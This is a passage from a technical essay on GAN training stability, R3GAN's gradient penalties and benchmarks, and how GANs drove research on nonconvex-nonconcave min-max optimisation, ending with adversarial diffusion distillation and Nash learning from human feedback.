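This is the original Dirac-GAN objective without its constant, so the pair circles in exactly the same way. Huang and colleagues prove that, without a penalty, training with the pairing loss can fail to converge. They also extend Mescheder and colleagues' local convergence theorem to the pairing loss with either R₁ or R₂, which applies the same penalty to generated images.

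They then trained small residual networks from random weights on the 1,000 combinations of stacked digits. The last column gives the KL divergence of the generated combinations from a uniform distribution.

| Loss | Penalties | Modes covered | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | R₁ | training diverged | – |
| Pairing | R₁ | training diverged | – |
| Original | R₁ and R₂ | 693 | 0.927 |
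| Pairing | R₁ and R₂ | 1,000 | 0.078 |

Training worked only with the second penalty, and the choice of loss then determined how many modes it covered. The KL values correspond to an even spread over about 396 combinations for the original loss and 925 for the pairing loss. These results are good evidence that stability and mode coverage are separate problems, as Sun and colleagues' analysis of bad basins implied.

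The failure with R₁ alone shows the limits of a theorem that holds only near the equilibrium. There, real and generated images nearly coincide, so a discriminator that is flat around the real images is also flat around the generated ones. At the start of training they are far apart, and a powerful discriminator can be flat around the real images but very steep elsewhere. Huang and colleagues observed that the discriminator's gradient on generated images exploded whenever training diverged. With the pairing loss, no strength of R₁ between 0.1 and 100 stabilised training. The Dirac-GAN could not have revealed this problem because its linear discriminator has the same slope everywhere, which makes R₁ and R₂ identical.

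R₁ alone did prevent BigGAN's collapse, however, and in Huang and colleagues' experiments a stripped-down StyleGAN2 with only R₁ trained stably on faces. Results also varied by dataset when they applied the penalties only once every eight batches to save computation. FID became slightly worse on faces and CIFAR-10, but training failed to converge on stacked digits and several two-dimensional datasets. Stacked digits may therefore be a harsher test of stability than photographs. The experiment has no run with R₂ alone, so it does not show whether both penalties are necessary.

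### Rebuilding StyleGAN2

StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN for faces, has many features that developers added to improve stability or image quality. Huang and colleagues removed these features and rebuilt the system in steps. They trained every version on 256 × 256 photographs of faces until the discriminator had processed five million real images.

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| Special features removed | 12.46 |
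| Pairing loss with R₁ and R₂ | 11.65 |
| Modern residual blocks | 9.95 |
| Wider blocks with grouped convolutions | 7.05 |

The new loss lowered FID by 0.81 and the new architecture lowered it by another 4.60, so the loss accounts for about 15% of the improvement over the stripped version. Huang and colleagues suggest that the old architecture limited the new loss, and they argue that a stable loss made the architectural changes possible. The table doesn't include the final architecture trained with the old loss, which would be needed to test how much the two changes depend on each other.

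The final R3GAN model reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. This gap reflects training as well as the loss and architecture, because Huang and colleagues trained the final model to convergence with tuned hyperparameters and a tuned schedule. At five million images, before that tuning, the gap was only 0.47. The result is still impressive because StyleGAN2 is well suited to faces. *StudioGAN* (2022), a large benchmark of GANs, found StyleGAN2 harder to train than BigGAN on datasets whose classes differ widely. R3GAN also had better recall than StyleGAN2, 0.49 against 0.43, which suggests that it covers more of the variety in the data.

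Several GANs have lower FIDs than R3GAN, but some of them use a classifier trained on ImageNet inside the discriminator. Their generators can learn to match the features that FID measures, and earlier work found that matching these features did not improve the images in tests with people. One such system, StyleGAN-XL, has a lower FID than R3GAN on CIFAR-10 (1.85 against 1.96) but also a lower recall (0.47 against 0.57).

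On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, R3GAN scored 2.09, compared with 4.06 for a deeper version of BigGAN and 2.23 for EDM, a diffusion model that runs its network 79 times per image. R3GAN processed a billion images during training, about three times as many as BigGAN's widest full version had processed when its training collapsed. But R3GAN's images had a quarter as many pixels, and Huang and colleagues had not yet tested higher resolutions on ImageNet. It is therefore uncertain whether R3GAN's loss would prevent BigGAN's late collapse at the original image size without the drop in quality.

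R3GAN is simpler than StyleGAN2 but still needs careful tuning. The penalty strength starts at 150 for the 256-pixel faces and 0.05 for CIFAR-10, a 3,000-fold difference, and falls to a tenth of its initial value early in training. The learning rate, weight averaging and one of Adam's settings also follow schedules. The local theory requires only a positive penalty strength, so it gives little help in choosing these values.

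### Which remedies the recipes kept

Although BigGAN and R3GAN are seven years apart, both use Adam and generate images from a moving average of the generator's weights. Neither uses extragradient, optimistic steps or negative momentum. *StudioGAN*'s software library reproduces 30 published GANs from interchangeable architectures, losses, regularisers and data augmentations, but its list of components has no category for optimisers.

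Gradient penalties have helped less consistently than averaging and better architectures. R3GAN depends on gradient penalties, but BigGAN rejected the R₁ penalty because it reduced image quality, and used spectral normalisation to limit the discriminator instead.

The theory of rotation did influence one optimiser setting, Adam's momentum. Both recipes set it to zero, whereas positive momentum is standard in most other deep learning. Huang and colleagues cite the result that negative momentum can help in games, but they chose zero to avoid having to tune another hyperparameter.

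## What the publication record shows about the rise of the subject

GANs seem to have influenced the theory of min-max problems more than the theory has influenced how people train GANs. But machine learning as a whole was growing quickly in the same years, and it had other uses for min-max problems. To test whether GANs and adversarial training made nonconvex-nonconcave problems central, one can check when the work appeared, what reasons researchers gave for it, and whether the other uses would have led them to the same problems.

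### When researchers posed the question

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Goodfellow and colleagues introduce GANs and note that their convergence proof does not cover network weights |
| 2016 | Goodfellow calls non-convergence the largest problem facing GANs |
| 2017 | Nagarajan and Kolter prove that GAN training can be locally stable; Mądry and colleagues cast adversarial training as a min-max problem |
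| 2018 | Mescheder and colleagues publish the Dirac-GAN; Daskalakis and Panageas describe where gradient descent-ascent can settle |
| 2020 | Jin and colleagues define local minimax points; Daskalakis and colleagues publish the first hardness proof |
| 2026 | Bernasconi and Castiglioni extend the hardness proof to separate constraints |

In 2016 Goodfellow already treated non-convergence as a question about games in general. He wrote that a general solution would have wide-reaching applications, including game-playing agents, defence against adversarial examples, domain adaptation, privacy and cryptography. These other reasons to study min-max problems therefore existed almost from the start, but he presented them as further uses for the solution to a GAN problem.

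Some of the mathematics is older. Evtushenko's local definition of a solution dates from 1974. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that conditions closely related to their weak Minty condition had been in the literature for at least two decades, although the known results guaranteed only eventual convergence, with no rate. But Razaviyayn, Huang and colleagues note in *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (2020), a survey for signal processing engineers, that researchers in classical optimisation and signal processing had rarely analysed nonconvex min-max problems rigorously.

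Reference lists give a rough idea of the timing. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite 13 papers in their two-paragraph review of nonconvex-nonconcave problems and the Minty condition, and the earliest is from 2017. They set out to describe recent work, so the list leans towards new papers, but the dates are still consistent with a field that began to grow quickly about three years after the first GAN.

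### Counts of papers

Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of papers on min-max problems, let alone on the nonconvex-nonconcave kind, but there are counts for related subjects. *3D GANs and Latent Space* (2023) gives the yearly number of Google Scholar results for GANs. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) gives the number of papers accepted by five large AI conferences and how many of those papers were about diffusion models, the main rival to GANs for generating images.

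| Year | Google Scholar results for GANs | Accepted papers, five conferences | Of these, on diffusion models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 6,760 | – | – |
| 2017 | 10,700 | 2,445 | almost none |
| 2018 | 17,500 | 3,614 | almost none |
| 2019 | 29,500 | 5,438 | almost none |
| 2020 | 41,900 | 6,389 | almost none |
| 2021 | 40,500 | 7,875 | – |
| 2022 | 23,300 (to June) | 8,733 | 128 |
| 2023 | – | 12,121 | 757 |
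| 2024 | – | 14,399 | 1,696 |
| 2025 | – | 19,800 | 2,101 |

The Google Scholar figure for 2014 cannot be right, because the first GAN paper appeared only in June of that year. The search probably also matched unrelated text, such as GaN, the formula for gallium nitride. Subtracting the 2014 figure from the later ones as background noise leaves about 3,900 results for 2017 and 35,100 for 2020, a ninefold rise. Accepted conference papers grew 2.6-fold over the same three years, so the growth of machine learning explains only part of the growth in GAN research. *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019) used a more careful, hand-picked sample of 463 papers and also found an increase every year from 2014 to 2019.

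Min-max problems remained a small subject within machine learning. *Learning representations of learning representations* (González-Márquez and Kobak, 2024) sorts the 24,445 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2024 by their authors' keywords. Its classes include 870 papers on adversarial examples and training, 790 on optimisation and 380 on GANs. The optimisation class covers convex, non-convex, stochastic, Bayesian and combinatorial optimisation, but none of its keywords is "min-max" or "minimax". *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) groups 36,113 ICLR submissions by the meaning of their titles and abstracts, and neither GANs nor min-max problems are among the ten largest groups. If nonconvex-nonconcave problems became central, it was to the theory of min-max optimisation rather than to machine learning as a whole.

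### The reasons that papers give

Diakonikolas and colleagues cite only adversarial training and GANs as motives for studying nonconvex-nonconcave objectives. Later papers give longer lists. *Consensus-Based Optimization for Saddle Point Problems* (2022) adds multi-agent reinforcement learning, fairness and several uses in signal processing. In September 2026, *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* listed seven areas, including robust control and fair representation learning, with GANs covered only as "generative modeling". But *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, from the same month, still opens its chapter on min-max problems with GANs.

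Such statements are weak evidence of cause. Authors have good reason to mention a popular application, and a paper that cites GANs as motivation may not have helped anyone train one. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (2024) cites GANs as part of its motivation, but its guarantees require f to be concave in y, which rules out most GANs. The September 2026 paper does not test its method on a GAN.

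The examples that theorists chose to analyse are better evidence than their papers' introductions, and they show that the theory was trying to explain failures already seen in GANs. The Dirac-GAN is a GAN with only two weights, and Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem depends on properties that only a generator and a discriminator have. In his 2023 talk *Game Theory & Machine Learning*, Daskalakis mentions robots, self-driving cars and economic policy as reasons to study learning with several agents. But to show that gradient methods cycle in practice, he uses Metz and colleagues' pictures of GANs trained on Gaussian clusters and handwritten digits.

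### Which other uses need the two-sided theory

In many of the other uses of min-max problems, f is nonconvex in x but concave in y. These uses can explain interest in min-max problems in general, but not in the harder nonconvex-nonconcave case.

| Use | What the maximising player controls | Nonconcave in y? |
|---|---|---|
| GANs | the discriminator's weights | yes |
| Adversarial training | changes to the input | yes |
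| Domain adaptation, fair representations | the weights of a second network | yes |
| Distributionally robust optimisation, worst-group fairness | weights on examples or groups | no, linear |
| Distributed computing | penalties for disagreement | no, linear |
| Radio communication with jammers | the jammers' power | no, concave |
| Multi-agent and robust reinforcement learning | an opponent's policy | usually, but often with helpful structure |

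Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the worst case over a set of possible data distributions. Suppose a model's average loss is 0.2 on one group in the data and 0.9 on another. If the adversary gives weight y to the second group and 1 − y to the first, the objective is 0.2 + 0.7y, which is linear in y however complicated the model is. Fairness methods that protect the worst-off group have the same form, as does Razaviyayn and colleagues' example of sharing transmission power to maximise the rate of a network's slowest user. The problem becomes nonconcave for the adversary when the adversary can move the examples instead of reweighting them, but that is close to adversarial training.

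In distributed computing, several machines each hold a copy of a variable and must agree on its value. The maximising player chooses a multiplier for each disagreement, and the objective is linear in those multipliers.

The jamming problem looks harder, because both sides choose power levels inside a logarithm. For a single user with signal strength c and background noise s, a jammer with power q reduces the transmission rate to

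$$\log\Big(1 + \frac{c}{s+q}\Big).$$

*Consensus-Based Optimization for Saddle Point Problems* asserts that most modern applications in signal processing and machine learning are nonconvex-nonconcave, but at least two of its three signal-processing examples, jamming and distributed processing, are concave in y when written as Razaviyayn and colleagues write them. In the jamming example, the rate is convex in q, as its second derivative confirms. With c = s = 1, for instance, the rate is 0.693 at q = 0, 0.405 at q = 1 and 0.288 at q = 2, so the middle value is below the average of the outer two. The jammer wants to make the rate small, and a convex function is easier to minimize than to maximize. The difficulty comes from the users, whose signals interfere with one another.

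Domain adaptation is a more plausible alternative cause. It adapts a classifier trained on one kind of data, such as product photographs, to work on another, such as snapshots. In the version that Ganin and colleagues introduced in 2015, one network extracts features from an image, a second is trained to identify the image's dataset from those features, and the first is trained to prevent this. Fair representation learning does the same with a sensitive attribute, such as gender, in place of the dataset. Both problems are nonconvex-nonconcave when the players are neural networks, and both could have led researchers to study convergence without GANs. But their second network does nearly the same job as a GAN's discriminator, so they are better seen as related to GANs than as an independent cause.

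Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. A player's payoff is usually not concave in its policy, since the probability of a sequence of moves is the product of the probabilities of each move. With two moves of probabilities a and b, the product ab is neither convex nor concave in the pair. In games such as poker, one can use the probabilities of whole sequences as the variables, and the payoff becomes linear in them. Daskalakis notes that no such change of variables is known for stochastic games, where moves also change the state of the world, but that algorithms can still learn their min-max solutions efficiently. Robust reinforcement learning, where the second player disturbs the environment, is a game of this type. These guarantees no longer apply once large neural networks represent the policies, so reinforcement learning gives a reason to study the nonconvex-nonconcave case. But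 much of the interest in multi-agent learning is in games between players whose goals only partly conflict, such as drivers or competing firms, and those games are not min-max problems.

All three signal-processing examples in Razaviyayn and colleagues' survey are linear or concave in the maximising variable. The examples that are nonconcave in that variable, such as GANs, robust training and poisoned training data, all involve a neural network on the maximising side or an attack on one. Neural networks made a theory of nonconvex-nonconcave problems necessary, and GANs and adversarial training were the most prominent of these problems.

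### After diffusion models overtook GANs

*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) reported that diffusion models had better FID scores than BigGAN on ImageNet. Diffusion models also avoid the min-max problem. By 2025 about 11% of the papers accepted at the five conferences were on diffusion models. González-Márquez and Kobak found that GANs and adversarial examples had gone out of fashion at ICLR by 2024. They inferred this from a map of abstracts coloured by year, so it indicates a smaller share of papers, not necessarily fewer papers.

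The absolute numbers fell less, if at all. The Google Scholar count for GANs fell slightly in 2021, but doubling the figure for the first half of 2022 gives 46,600, more than in any earlier year. Waseda University's *New pages* reports that researcher Nicholas Carlini's well-known list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025. Waseda's automatic continuation of the list found another 2,806 over the following year.

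GANs also remained in use outside mainstream image generation. *Comprehensive Exploration of Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) reviewed 417 models for producing artificial data and found that GANs had quickly overtaken other approaches after 2014 and attracted the most citations. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025), in a version updated to June 2026, counts 21 publications on GANs for cyber defence in 2021, 75 in 2024 and 73 in 2025. These publication figures are weak evidence of how many organisations rely on such systems.

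Researchers kept publishing theoretical work, including hardness proofs in February, June and October 2026 and new algorithms such as those by Shi and Luo. Without yearly counts, one cannot tell whether they would have published more if GANs had stayed dominant. The number of recent papers is also a weaker sign of interest than it used to be, since an automated system carried out nearly all the research for one of the 2026 results on one-sided problems.

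At least two things could explain why the theory outlasted the GAN boom. The 2020 hardness proof left well-defined open problems that theorists could pursue regardless of which image generators people used. The audience may also have widened. *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex nonconcave minimax problems* (2026) cites work on power grids, mobile facility scheduling and resilient engineering systems, topics that belong more to operations research than to machine learning.

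### Adversarial losses inside diffusion models

Discriminators became useful again because diffusion models are slow. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it over many steps. Taking a single step instead gives blurry images because the model predicts an average of the possible images. For example, if the data are −1 and 1 in equal numbers, the prediction from pure noise with the smallest average squared error is 0, which never occurs in the data. A discriminator can distinguish 0 from the data, so an adversarial loss pushes a one-step generator towards −1 or 1.

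*Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method behind the image generator SDXL Turbo. The generator starts from the weights of a trained diffusion model and learns to produce an image in one to four steps. One loss keeps its images close to what a frozen diffusion model would produce, and a second comes from a discriminator. Both losses were necessary for good results. With four steps, the generator matched the quality of SDXL, a leading diffusion model of the time that normally takes dozens of steps.

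This game is easier than training a GAN from random weights because the generator begins close to a good solution, the frozen model keeps it there, and most of the discriminator is a frozen image-recognition network with small trainable parts on top. Sauer and colleagues also applied the R₁ penalty from Mescheder and colleagues' convergence theorem, but to the discriminator's internal features instead of the pixels. So at least one remedy with roots in the theory of small games was used in large image generators after GANs had lost their lead.

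### Preference training as a game

Developers commonly train language models on human judgements of which of two responses is better. The usual method turns these judgements into a score for each response and trains the model to produce responses with high scores. This is ordinary maximisation, but it assumes that preferences are consistent. If people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time, no set of scores can reproduce their preferences, because A would have to score above B, B above C and C above A.

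Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the score with a game. Let P(π beats π′) be the probability that people prefer a response from model π to one from model π′. The aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi').$$

In the example, the solution is to give each response a third of the time. A model that does this wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent. By contrast, a model that always answers A loses 70% of the time to one that always answers C.

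If the players choose probabilities directly, the game is convex-concave, as with GANs, so it has a solution, although plain gradient steps can circle it. Munos and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from a reference model and prove that the last iterate of their algorithm then converges, without averaging. The proof covers models that store a separate probability for every response. For real language models, they adapt the algorithm to network weights and test it on summarising text. The objective is no longer convex-concave in those weights.
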